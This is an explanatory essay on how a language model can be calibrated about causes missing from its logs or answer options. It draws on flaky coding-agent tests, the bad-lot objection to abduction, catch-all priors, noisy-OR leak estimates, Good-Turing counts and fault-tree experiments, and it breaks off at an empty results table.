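# Calibrated uncertainty about causes lying outside a model's observation window

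## Causes a model cannot see, and what calibration about them means

Many people now ask a language model why something happened. The model works from part of the situation, such as a log, a case history, or a list of possible answers, and sometimes the true cause is not in that material. A model's uncertainty about such causes is calibrated if, over many cases, a cause missing from its material turns out to be the true one about as often as the model's probabilities imply.

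A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. Suppose one edits a file in a project and then runs the project's tests, which are short programs that check whether the software still works. A test that passed earlier now fails because another process, running at the same time, changed a shared database that the test reads. The agent's log contains only the edit and the failure. If a user asks why the test failed, the edit is the obvious answer, even though it did not cause the failure.

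This case is ordinary. *FlakyGuard* (2025) is about repairing flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on another with the same code. It lists "state pollution" as one cause, where tests running in parallel alter each other's state through shared variables, files or databases. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes the same problem among coding agents. One agent prepared a file of test data, another agent replaced it at the same location, and the first agent carried on with the wrong data.

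A model's observation window is the material it can use about the case at hand: the prompt, the documents and logs in its context, and the results its tools have returned so far. A visible cause is a candidate cause mentioned or shown in the window, in this case the edit. An outside cause is one that is neither mentioned nor shown there, in this case the other process's change to the database. The outside probability is the probability the model assigns to the true cause being an outside cause.

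The window includes only what the agent has actually read, so data it could have read but didn't are outside it. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) examined agents that diagnose failures in IT services and often found that the decisive data existed but the agent had never fetched them. If the coding agent opens the database's own history, the change becomes a visible cause. General knowledge does not widen the window. A model that has learned from many discussions of shared databases can suggest that some other process interfered, but this is still an outside cause because nothing in the record of this case mentions such a process. Without such knowledge, the model would have no grounds for assigning any particular probability to outside causes.

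### Three situations that look alike

Suppose the log had a third entry, showing that another process wrote to the database shortly before the test ran, but not what it wrote. The edit and the write would then both be visible causes, but the agent would lack the evidence to single one out. A record that fits two or more different causes is undetermined. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) uses a strict version of this idea. It takes two runs of an agent system in which the fault entered at different steps, and removes details until the model receives identical text for both. Nobody could tell from that text where the fault entered, so the benchmark treats any single answer as unsupported, even one that happens to be right.

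When the record doesn't determine the cause, a sensible answer divides most of the probability between the edit and the write, and the probability of an outside cause can stay small. A further observation could identify the cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends running the same code in an environment changed in a controlled way and checking whether the failure follows the code. If the edited file passes its test against a clean copy of the database, the write becomes more likely to be the cause.

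In the original case, too, the log doesn't determine the cause, since it would look the same whether the edit or the unseen change broke the test. The difference is that one of the two possible causes never appears in the log, so reading it more carefully won't reveal that cause. Similarly, a multiple-choice question may leave the true cause out of its options. Real records also have such gaps. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that many of the labelled causes in one collection of service failures are infrastructure nodes, the machines underneath the services, which produce no entries in the traces (step-by-step records of what the software did). These machines are outside causes for a diagnostic agent that works from traces alone.

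Some records show that information is missing. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes an agent that could tell from a truncated message that one process was waiting for a lock on a database row, but not which process held the lock. The full report was in the database server's own log, which the agent could not access. The agent at least knew that some process held the lock, whereas the log with only an edit and a failure contains no sign that anything is missing.

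A cause may also be one that nobody, including the model, has thought of. Suppose the test failed because of a defect in the database software that no one has yet discovered or imagined. The agent cannot recall this explanation from its training, and the user cannot add it to a list. The agent can only account for it by assigning probability to the catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed explanations is true. This defect lies outside the window, as the shared database did, but a better search of memory would have turned up only the shared database, which any experienced programmer can think of.

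When reading test results, it matters whether the correct answer was among the options. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models some questions whose answers nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each question had four options, one of them correct. Strong models tended to state a confidence of 25%, the figure for a pure guess, although they guessed right more often than that. This is evidence about how models handle missing information when the answer is on the list, but the design could not test whether the same models would have set aside any probability for a fifth colour.

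### Abduction and partial observability

The agent's problem bears on what philosophers call abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to its explanation. The word has two senses. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined it, used it to mean forming explanatory hypotheses. In his scheme, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, one observes a surprising fact, notices that it would be expected if some hypothesis were true, and concludes that there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true.

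The failed test fits this scheme. If the edit had broken the program, the failure would be a matter of course, so there is reason to suspect the edit. But the failure would also be a matter of course if another process had changed the database, so the scheme gives equal reason to suspect that. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt also objected that the hypothesis already appears in the scheme's second premise, so someone must have thought of it beforehand. The scheme therefore cannot suggest the shared database as a cause to an agent that has not already thought of it.

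In the modern sense, abduction means choosing among explanations, and is also called inference to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the textbook rule: from the evidence and a set of candidate explanations, infer that the candidate that best explains the evidence is true. A long-standing objection is that the best candidate in the set may be false. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, joins the two senses into a sequence in which a reasoner generates hypotheses and then selects one. It finds that the most common kind of test gives the model candidates and asks it to pick or rank them. Such tests omit generation, which is where the coding agent fails, because it can't select another explanation if the edit is the only one it generates.

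The other body of theory, from operations research and artificial intelligence, concerns partial observability, which arises when an agent cannot see the full state of its world. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot in an office building where many corridors look the same. They argue that the robot should hold a belief state, a probability distribution over all the states the world might be in. They reject simply assuming that it is in the most probable place, because an agent that ignores its own uncertainty will not know when to stop and look for a landmark. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, apply this notation to language models, writing the belief at time t as P(s_t | h_t), the probability of each hidden state s given the history h of observations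 and actions.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The other three look identical, and the agent starts with a probability of one third on each. It tries to step east, which succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west. If the end of the row blocks its move, it stays put. After the step, it does not see the goal. If it started in the first square, it has probably moved to the second, and if it started in the fourth, it has probably stayed there. If it started in the second, it would probably have reached the goal, which the observation rules out. The probabilities for the four squares, in order, are now 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another step east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so the agent's belief has become quite definite even though it has never seen which square it is in.

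For the coding agent, the hidden state includes the contents of the database. The agent should assign some probability to the data having changed since the last successful run, and update it as evidence comes in. *Belief Memory* (2026) observes that current agents instead tend to store in memory, as settled facts, conclusions drawn from partial evidence. If an agent records that "the edit broke the test", it discards its uncertainty about the cause, and every later step relies on that note.

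A belief state can account for an unseen fact only if someone has included that possibility in the model. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of how the world works, with every possible state written out. Kumar and colleagues also specify the states by hand, in a household game where an agent looks for an object. When the agent finds a cupboard empty, it sets that cupboard's probability to zero and redistributes the probability among the remaining places. This is correct as long as the object is in one of the listed places. If the coding agent lists only "the edit is faulty" and "the test is faulty", and then finds that the test is sound, the same calculation assigns all the probability to the edit, even if the cause is something else.

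### What calibration asks of the outside probability

Calibration is a standard for judging whether a model's probabilities are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a model as calibrated if a share p of the predictions it makes with confidence p is correct. This definition applies only to a set of predictions, not to a single one.

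Suppose a model diagnoses 200 failed tests and assigns a 10% probability of an outside cause to half of them and 60% to the other half. Engineers then establish the cause of every failure. They find outside causes in 10 of the 100 tests rated at 10% and in 60 of the 100 rated at 60%, so the model is calibrated. If they had found 30 outside causes among the tests rated at 10%, the model's estimate for that group would have been a third of the observed rate, although no single case could have shown the error. A model that assigned 35% to every test would also be calibrated, since 70 of the 200 tests had outside causes, but its estimates would not help engineers decide which failures to investigate beyond the log.

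Calibration is also separate from accuracy. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' tests, five of the fifteen models scored worse than someone who guesses at random and says they are guessing, even though several of those five answered a reasonable share of the questions correctly.

If a model gives the edit a 60% probability, the remaining 40% covers other visible causes as well as causes outside the window, so we can't work out the outside probability from the model's confidence in its top answer alone. An example with invented numbers has 100 failures whose logs show both an edit and a software library upgrade, and two models that each repeat their own answer for every failure.

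| | Edit | Library upgrade | Outside cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cause, out of 100 failures | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Probabilities from model A | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Probabilities from model B | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Both models put 60% on the edit, which is the cause in 60 of 100 failures, so a test that looked only at the top answer would find them equally well calibrated. But model B rules out the database, which caused 30 of the failures, and a programmer who follows it will check the edit and then the library, but never the database. Low confidence in the top answer also doesn't necessarily mean that the outside probability is high. If the log shows both the edit and a write to the database, but not which one caused the failure, 50% confidence in the top answer may be exactly right and the outside probability close to zero.

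### Abstention and the two error rates

Abstention means declining to name a cause because the evidence does not support one. A probability alone does not determine whether a model abstains. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured models' confidence in their answers to factual questions, then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. The models behaved as though they compared their confidence with a threshold. One model abstained less often when the researchers raised its internal confidence signal and more often when they lowered it.

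With a threshold of 50%, both models in the table name the edit, and with a threshold of 80%, both abstain. The two models therefore behave alike at each threshold, even though only one of them allows for an outside cause. A model that assigns a high probability to an outside cause also doesn't have to abstain, since it can give a useful answer such as "most likely something not recorded in this log".

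Stated confidence is also an imperfect substitute. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had models answer questions, rate their confidence and later decide whether to stand by their answers. The ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The median gap was 0.13 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, while probabilities taken directly from the model's output showed almost no gap. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, not diagnostic, but the result is reason enough to measure probability, stated confidence and abstention separately.

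Recognising an abstention takes some care. A model may decline to answer for reasons unrelated to evidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, for example, most of the refusals on one group of questions concerned copyright. A model may also abstain and answer in the same response, as in "I cannot tell from this log, but it was probably the edit". *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore records the abstention and the attempted answer separately, and calls the combination partial abstention.

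An agent can make two opposite errors. It can name a visible cause that the evidence does not support, such as blaming the edit based on two log entries. It can also abstain, or point to some unseen influence, when the record contains enough evidence to identify the cause. For example, it might still suspect the environment when the error message quotes the edited line and that line has a typing error. Unsupported answers lead people to repair code that works, and needless doubt leaves real faults in place.

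The unsupported-answer rate is the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model names a cause. The needless-abstention rate is the share of answerable cases in which it abstains. Zhu and Pu define both in the same way under slightly different names. If a model names a cause in 30 of 40 cases that call for abstention and abstains in 6 of 60 answerable cases, its unsupported-answer rate is 75% and its needless-abstention rate is 10%. Both rates are needed because a model can bring the first to zero by never answering, or the second to zero by always answering. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier question-answering research showing that large models tend to answer wrongly when the supplied text is insufficient, whereas small ones abstain or err even when it is sufficient.

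The two rates do not capture wrong claims that the cause lay outside the log. If an agent meets the typing error and declares "another process changed the database", it has given a wrong answer to an answerable case rather than abstained, so the needless-abstention rate does not count it. To catch this habit, a tester has to count such answers separately, or ask the agent for the probability that the cause lay outside the log and check it against the cases where the cause was in the log.

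## How much probability an unseen cause deserves

A tester can check a model's outside probability against the causes that engineers later establish, but the model needs some basis for choosing the number. The quality of the visible explanations doesn't provide one, because the edit may explain the failed test far better than anything else in the log even if the causes of such failures are often missing from the log. Philosophers have debated this problem since 1989 as the "bad lot" objection to inference to the best explanation.

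### The bad lot argument

The objection comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). It has five steps:

1. Inference to the best explanation selects from the hypotheses that people have actually proposed.
2. The selection is comparative. It shows that one hypothesis does better than its listed rivals, all of which may be false.
3. To believe a hypothesis is at least to think it more likely true than false.
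4. The best hypothesis in a set can be more likely true than false only if the set probably contains the truth.
5. Comparing the hypotheses gives no reason to think that the set contains the truth.

Anyone who believes the best explanation therefore relies on an earlier belief about the set, which did not come from the rule. The fourth step is to add the probabilities of the listed explanations. If the explanations exclude one another, the sum is the probability that one of them is true. If an agent assigns 40% to an outside cause, the visible causes share the other 60%, so the edit can have at most 60%, however unlikely the other visible causes are.

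Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), in *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, which van Fraassen co-wrote, hold that his bad-lot argument only asks for reasons to believe that the truth is among the hypotheses being considered. On their reading, the argument doesn't call for a high probability of an unseen cause, but it implies that the coding agent must get that probability from something other than its ranking of visible causes. Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, gives the argument a stronger premise, that the truth is always more likely to lie among hypotheses nobody has considered. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues reject a similar reading by another critic.

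Van Fraassen's second argument would make the probability of an unseen cause high. He argues that many theories nobody has formulated explain the evidence as well as our best one, and since they contradict each other, most are false. We know nothing else that bears on the truth of our own theory, so we should treat it as a random member of this mostly false class. He says he thinks he knows what is wrong with this reasoning, and keeps it only as a criticism of inference to the best explanation on its own terms. It would mislead a programmer diagnosing a failed test, because the countless conceivable causes aren't equally probable. A thousand exotic ones can have a combined probability of one in a thousand.

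Van Fraassen considers the reply that people have to choose among the hypotheses they have. He answers that circumstances can force someone to act on the best available option, but not to believe that it is a good one. In an example he borrows from William James, a walker in the mountains must jump a crevasse or spend the night in the open. If exposure means almost certain death, she should jump even if she expects to fall. An agent that must get the tests passing is in a similar position. Undoing the edit is easy, so it may be a sensible first move even if the edit is probably harmless. A tester therefore cannot infer how much probability the agent gives to an unseen cause from the first repair it tries.

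### Replies to the argument

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach argues that if the objection counts against any form of inference, it counts against all of them. Modus ponens, the pattern "if p then q; p; therefore q", can lead to false conclusions when its premises are false, and nobody considers that a flaw in the pattern. Schupbach regards a poor set of explanations as bad input, like false premises.

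Dellsén answers with an example in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (2017). Someone hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and finds that some cheese has disappeared. The only explanations they have thought of are an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these. If they infer a prank for that reason, they start from true premises but reach an improbable conclusion, because there is almost certainly a mouse. This inference therefore differs from modus ponens, which can never lead from true premises to an improbable conclusion.

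Schupbach could instead judge the rule only by cases in which the set contains the truth. Dellsén shows that a plainly bad inference would also meet this standard: a source has proposed several hypotheses, all but the last have turned out false, so the last is true. The coding agent makes this mistake if it rules out the test as the cause and concludes that the edit must be at fault.

Dellsén also examines a defence by Peter Lipton, who argued that scientists could not rank theories reliably unless their background theories were largely true, so they must be good at coming up with true theories. Dellsén replies that a person can rank theories exactly as the evidence supports them and still be wrong, because evidence can mislead. Likewise, a model with extensive knowledge of software may correctly rank the edit above a library upgrade but lack the evidence that would reveal the database change.

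Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, instead rewrites the rule. His first example is a man who finds a mess in the kitchen and, being angry with one roommate, blames him without thinking of the other, who is just as likely to have made it. Davey considers this careless. He requires the reasoner to be justified in believing that a hypothesis is the best of all "easily available" explanations, including any the reasoner would find by calming down, checking a textbook or asking a knowledgeable friend. The reasoner doesn't have to think of them all, and a large enough sample may suffice, but overlooking a highly plausible one defeats the justification. By this standard, the coding agent isn't justified in blaming the edit if it has never thought of the shared database.

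Diligence is not always enough. In another of Davey's examples, someone searches an unfamiliar forest for Bigfoot and finds nothing. The best explanation is that no Bigfoot lives there, but the searcher knows too little about the forest to expect this explanation to survive further exploration. Davey's final rule therefore also requires the reasoner to be justified in believing that the hypothesis would remain the best if inquiry continued freely.

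This rule avoids bad lots by requiring much the same belief that van Fraassen said was missing. Davey accepts that the rule may be redundant, since evidence strong enough to satisfy it might support the hypothesis directly. But he explains how someone could obtain such evidence without listing every rival. He draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. In her example, the physicist Jean Perrin studied Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Any cause outside the liquid would have made the particles move in a coordinated pattern, so by finding no such pattern, Perrin ruled out all outside causes at once.

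A programmer can do something similar by running the edited code on a fresh machine with a clean database. If the edited code still fails the test there and the old code passes, the failure doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the old environment, including things nobody has thought of. An undiscovered defect in the database software could still contribute, since the fresh machine runs the same software.

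Davey's rule is unsuitable for setting probabilities because it can make a belief easier to justify when evidence becomes unavailable. He accepts that if an asteroid destroyed the forest, the belief that Bigfoot never lived there would be easier to justify, because no further evidence could overturn it. By the same reasoning, a disk failure that wiped the database's history would make it easier to justify blaming the edit. But losing the history doesn't change how often other processes break tests, so a calibrated probability of an outside cause should stay the same.

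Dellsén prefers to weaken the conclusion, treating the best available explanation as a working hypothesis for further investigation. Shaffer holds that real reasoners, who know only some of the possible explanations, may rationally accept the best of them for the time being. Davey objects that this kind of acceptance isn't belief, and van Fraassen was writing about belief. The distinction between acceptance and belief suits a debugging agent, which can examine the edit first while giving it only a 30% probability of being the cause.

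### What the history of science adds

Kyle Stanford, another philosopher of science, asks how often lists of explanations have been incomplete. In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001), he argues that if scientists repeatedly fail to conceive of explanations that the existing evidence would support equally well, this undermines our warrant for current theories. According to Votsis's review, Stanford's later book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) claims that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theories they held. The book's main cases are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's.

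This gives the bad lot argument the evidence it lacked about how often the truth has been missing from the set. Its weakness is the inference from past theories to a particular present one. Ruhmkorff, in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019), denies that history provides such evidence for particular fields of science. He thinks the real task for defenders of current theories is to show that no plausible alternatives are likely to remain, which science may manage in the long run. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that the probability of an unconceived rival depends on factors such as how the scientific community is organised and how long ago the theory appeared.

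Dellsén's point rests on an analysis of the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", and a simple calculation shows how it applies to causes. Suppose 30 of 100 failures have outside causes, and a search beyond the log would find half of them. The search finds 15, leaving 85 failures in which it finds nothing. Fifteen of those still have outside causes, so an unsuccessful search should lower the probability of an outside cause from 30% to about 18%. If the search would find 90% of outside causes, the probability falls to about 4%. If nobody has searched, it stays at 30%, no matter how long the edit has been the only known candidate cause.

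### Bayes' theorem and the catch-all hypothesis

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Each hypothesis has a prior, its probability before the evidence, and a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. To allow for causes that nobody has listed, one can add the catch-all hypothesis K, that none of the listed hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ is true. The revised probability of K given the evidence E is then

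P(K|E) = P(K)P(E|K) / [P(H₁)P(E|H₁) + … + P(Hₙ)P(E|Hₙ) + P(K)P(E|K)]

Including K, the hypothesis that none of the others is true, guarantees that the list contains the truth. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a hypothesis generally makes no concrete predictions. If physicists compare Einstein's special relativity with Lorentz's theory of the ether, "neither of these is true" gives them nothing to test. Dellsén makes a similar point about a ransacked house. The hypothesis that there was no break-in doesn't explain the broken lock, so a rule that compares explanations would rank almost any story above its bare denial.

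In probability terms, P(E|K) is an average of the likelihoods of all the unlisted hypotheses, weighted by how probable each would be if K were true. Nobody can calculate this average without knowing what the hypotheses are. Suppose the coding agent gives a faulty edit a prior of 0.5 and a likelihood of 0.8, and a faulty test a prior of 0.3 and a likelihood of 0.2. The remaining prior of 0.2 goes to the catch-all. The results depend on a number that the agent has no obvious way to obtain:

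| Assumed P(E\|K) | Faulty edit | Faulty test | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 11% | 18% |
| 1 | 61% | 9% | 30% |

Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist, argued in 1970 that every seriously proposed hypothesis should receive a prior high enough for evidence to favour it, and that the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true, should have a prior too. If someone later thinks of a new hypothesis, its prior can come out of the catch-all's. This keeps the probability from all going to the listed hypotheses, but it doesn't settle how large the catch-all's prior should be or what its likelihood is.

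Wesley Salmon concluded in 1990 that no one could estimate the likelihood, since doing so would mean predicting the future of science. He recommended comparing only the listed hypotheses with each other, because the catch-all cancels out of the ratio between them. In the table, the edit is always about 6.7 times as probable as a faulty test. That ratio is enough to decide which to investigate first, but it leaves the probability of an outside cause undefined.

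Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn kept the catch-all in their "open-minded Bayesianism" (2016), but represented it by a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. In the example, an agent that knew nothing about P(E|K) would report a range of 0 to 30% for the outside probability. The range reflects what the agent doesn't know, but a tester can't check it in the same way as a single probability.

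Their theory also has a rule for adding a new hypothesis. It splits the old catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, and keeps the ratios among the older hypotheses the same. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø had proposed a similar rule in 2013 for "growing awareness", in which a person learns of possibilities they had not considered. Suppose that, before the test runs, a colleague mentions that other processes can change the database. The agent might move 0.15 of the catch-all's 0.2 to this new hypothesis, leaving the edit at 0.5 and the faulty test at 0.3.

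The rule can fail when new information affects some of the old hypotheses more than others. An agent that learns the test reads a shared database might also suspect that the test was carelessly written, which should raise the probability of a faulty test relative to a faulty edit.

The catch-all is less troublesome for failed tests than for theories of physics. A programmer can run a test many times without the edit and count the failures. This measures how often all other causes combined make the test fail, even if the programmer doesn't know what they are.

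### The leak

Causal probability models include this background rate as the leak. In a noisy-OR model, which Judea Pearl helped to popularise in the 1980s, each cause that is present has its own chance of producing the effect, and the effect occurs if at least one does. Max Henrion later added a leak to represent all unlisted causes.

Suppose the log shows that someone made an edit, so the visible cause C is known to be present. Let m be the probability that the edit makes the test fail, and b the leak, the probability that something outside the log does. The test passes only if neither happens. If the two act independently, the probability of a pass is (1-b)(1-m), and the probability of a failure is therefore

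P(E|C) = 1-(1-b)(1-m)

The test can fail in three ways. The edit alone causes the failure with probability m(1-b), outside causes alone with probability b(1-m), and both together with probability mb. These probabilities add up to the formula above. Once the test has failed, the probability that outside causes alone were responsible is b(1-m) divided by P(E|C). The following figures assume that m is 0.2.

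| Leak b | Edit alone | Outside alone | Both | Any failure | Outside alone, given a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.08/0.28, about 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.24/0.44, about 0.55 |

With a leak of 0.1, outside causes rarely break the test, yet they alone account for more than a quarter of the failures that follow an edit, because the edit itself isn't very likely to break the test. If the leak is only 0.01 and the edit's chance of breaking the test is 0.02, outside causes alone still account for about a third of failures. If the leak is 0.1 and the edit breaks the test nine times in ten, their share is only about 1%. An agent therefore has to compare the leak with how likely the visible cause is to break the test, and can't dismiss outside causes just because the test seldom fails by itself.

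A leak of zero makes the outside probability zero, and no further evidence about the failure can raise it. An agent that always blames the most suspicious entry in its log behaves as though the leak were zero.

The table also shows why a tester must decide in advance how to count failures with two causes. With a leak of 0.1, an outside cause is the only cause of 29% of failures but contributes to 36%. A model that reports 36% could look overconfident if engineers label a failure as "outside" only when the edit was harmless.

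Further details of the failure can change these figures. Suppose the error message reports a missing database row, and such messages are six times as common when the outside alone causes the failure as when the edit alone does. Setting aside failures with both causes, the odds of outside to edit rise from 0.08:0.18 to 0.48:0.18, so the outside has a probability of about 73%. Another visible cause makes the outside less probable. Leaving the error message aside, if the log also shows a library upgrade with a 0.2 chance of breaking the test, the outside alone accounts for 15% of failures instead of 29%.

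The noisy-OR model assumes that each cause can produce the failure on its own. Suppose the edit makes the test read the shared database for the first time, and the test then fails because another process interferes. This failure requires both the edit and the interference, so the noisy-OR formula doesn't describe it, and there is no clear answer to whether the edit or the other process was the cause.

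Estimating m by comparing failure rates with and without edits can also mislead when something else makes both edits and failures more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of children who play violent video games and are aggressive in the playground, where a third factor such as bullying may cause both. Similarly, programmers may make most of their edits at busy times, when other processes are also most likely to change the database. Anyone relying on the comparison would then attribute to the edits some failures that the other processes caused.

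### Estimating the leak from resolved cases

The most direct evidence comes from similar failures whose causes engineers have established. Suppose a team has records of 1,000 test runs that each followed an edit, and 280 of them failed. The engineers traced 180 failures only to the edit, 80 only to something outside the log, and 20 to both. For another failure of this kind, the outside probability is 80/280, or about 0.29. The leak is instead calculated from the 800 runs in which the edit did no harm. Of those, 80 failed anyway, so the leak is 80/800, or 0.1.

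The two have different uses, and confusing them would be a serious mistake. For a typical edit, the team can use 0.29 directly. For an unusual one, the team can keep the leak at 0.1 and change m. For example, an edit that only corrects a comment in the code has perhaps a 1% chance of breaking the test, so an outside cause alone would account for about 91% of failures after such an edit.

Both estimates depend on the resolved cases resembling the new one and on the log recording the same kinds of events. If the team starts logging database writes, the log will show some causes it used to miss, and the old figures will be too high. Measured frequencies exist for some kinds of software, but they apply to a new case only where these conditions hold. Researchers have also fitted leak probabilities to language models' causal judgments, but these describe the assumptions behind the judgments, and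 those assumptions may be wrong.

The engineers' own conclusions can also be biased. If they stop investigating once they find a suspicious edit, they will blame it for failures it didn't cause, and the estimated leak will be too low. Hard cases may stay unresolved because their causes lie outside the log. Suppose engineers resolve 200 of 280 failures and find that outside causes alone produced 40 of them, or 20%. Depending on what caused the other 80, the true share of all 280 could be anywhere from 14% to 43%.

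A small sample of resolved cases may contain no outside causes even if they sometimes occur, so their absence doesn't justify a probability of zero. If outside causes were behind 5% of such failures, a sample of 30 would contain none about one time in five. A simple correction from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace adds one to the number of outside causes and two to the number of cases. With no outside causes in 30 cases, the estimate is 1/32, or about 3%.

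### Estimating the chance of a new kind of cause

A team may also want to know how likely the next failure is to have a kind of cause it has never seen. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is N₁/N, where N is the number of failures so far and N₁ is the number of kinds of cause that have occurred exactly once. If 200 failures include 14 kinds of cause seen once each, the estimate is 14/200, or 0.07.

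Leaving out each of the 200 incidents in turn shows why this works. For 14 of them, no incident of the same kind appears among the other 199. Each of those 14 would have been a new kind to someone who had seen only the rest, so about 7% of incidents are new relative to a collection of this size. The method doesn't require guessing how many kinds remain undiscovered or what they are.

The 0.07, like the 0.29 above, is a share of incidents and not a leak. If it also holds for the 280 failures, about 20 of them had new kinds of cause. If those causes lay outside the log and acted alone, they broke about 20 of the 800 runs in which the edit did no harm, so they contribute about 0.025 to the leak.

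A new kind of cause may be visible in the log, and a familiar one, such as interference with a shared database, may lie outside it. If the team has counted the outside share from resolved cases, it should not add 0.07 to that share, because the count already includes outside causes that were new when they occurred. The addition makes sense only if the team has built its estimate from a catalogue of known outside causes, and then only for the new kinds that the log would not show.

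The estimate assumes that incidents are independent and that the mix of causes stays the same. A major software upgrade can introduce many new kinds of fault at once, making an estimate based on older incidents too low. An outage that produces 50 incident reports violates independence, because it adds 50 to N without adding 50 separate observations.

The estimate also depends on how finely the team classifies causes. If it puts every incident in its own category, all 200 are singletons and the estimate is 1. If it puts everything under "code" or "environment", and both have occurred more than once, the estimate is 0. The team therefore needs to settle its categories before counting, and to make them specific enough that knowing an incident's category would help someone find the fault.

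## Tests that remove the correct answer from the choices

One way to test whether people allow for missing causes is to remove a cause from a list and see how they redistribute its probability. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein did this in 1978 using a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which one group of college students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two more groups saw trees that lacked three of the six main branches. The researchers warned these groups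 that the remaining branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

If these two groups had held the same beliefs about cars as the first group, they would have moved all of the missing branches' probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. The researchers later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" after removal | What it should have been |
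|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, students who could see the missing branches gave them 39% of the probability, but removing those branches raised "other" by only about 6 points. The rest went to the remaining branches, and the battery's share grew from 26% to 43%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. But on the same pruned tree, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to "other", compared with about 16% for the students, so expertise may have helped somewhat, though only 29 mechanics took part.

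The last column comes from other people's estimates, since nobody counted real breakdowns. The experiment therefore shows that the groups can't all have been right, but not which group was badly calibrated. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that much of the error came from availability, because causes missing from the page came to mind less easily. Ambiguous categories added to the error, because a person can file a missing cause under a branch that is still there. Someone who thinks of a corroded cable, for example, might count it as a battery problem. The study also varied how credible the tree seemed, to test whether people trusted whoever drew it to have listed everything important, and found that credibility accounted for none of the error.

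### The same test for a language model

The usual test for language models starts from a multiple-choice question with a known answer. Suppose a question describes a car with dim headlights and an engine that won't turn over, and offers four causes: a flat battery, an empty fuel tank, worn spark plugs and a flooded engine. The tester first asks the question with all four choices to learn whether the model can answer it. The tester then removes the flat battery from the choices, asks again in a new conversation, and records whether the model picks one of the remaining causes.

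The battery is now an outside cause, but the dim headlights still point to it, so a model that knows about cars has enough information to reject the list. This makes the test easier than the coding agent's case, where nothing in the log pointed to the database.

Results depend heavily on which answers the tester permits. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of asking multiple-choice questions about videos. The first asked only for the letter of an option. The second added "none of the above" to the options. The third left the options unchanged but told the model it could write "none of the above" if no option was correct. The table gives results for some of the models on one set of questions.

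| Model | Correct when the answer is present | Rejects the list: no way out offered | Rejects the list: "none of the above" listed | Rejects the list: may write "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
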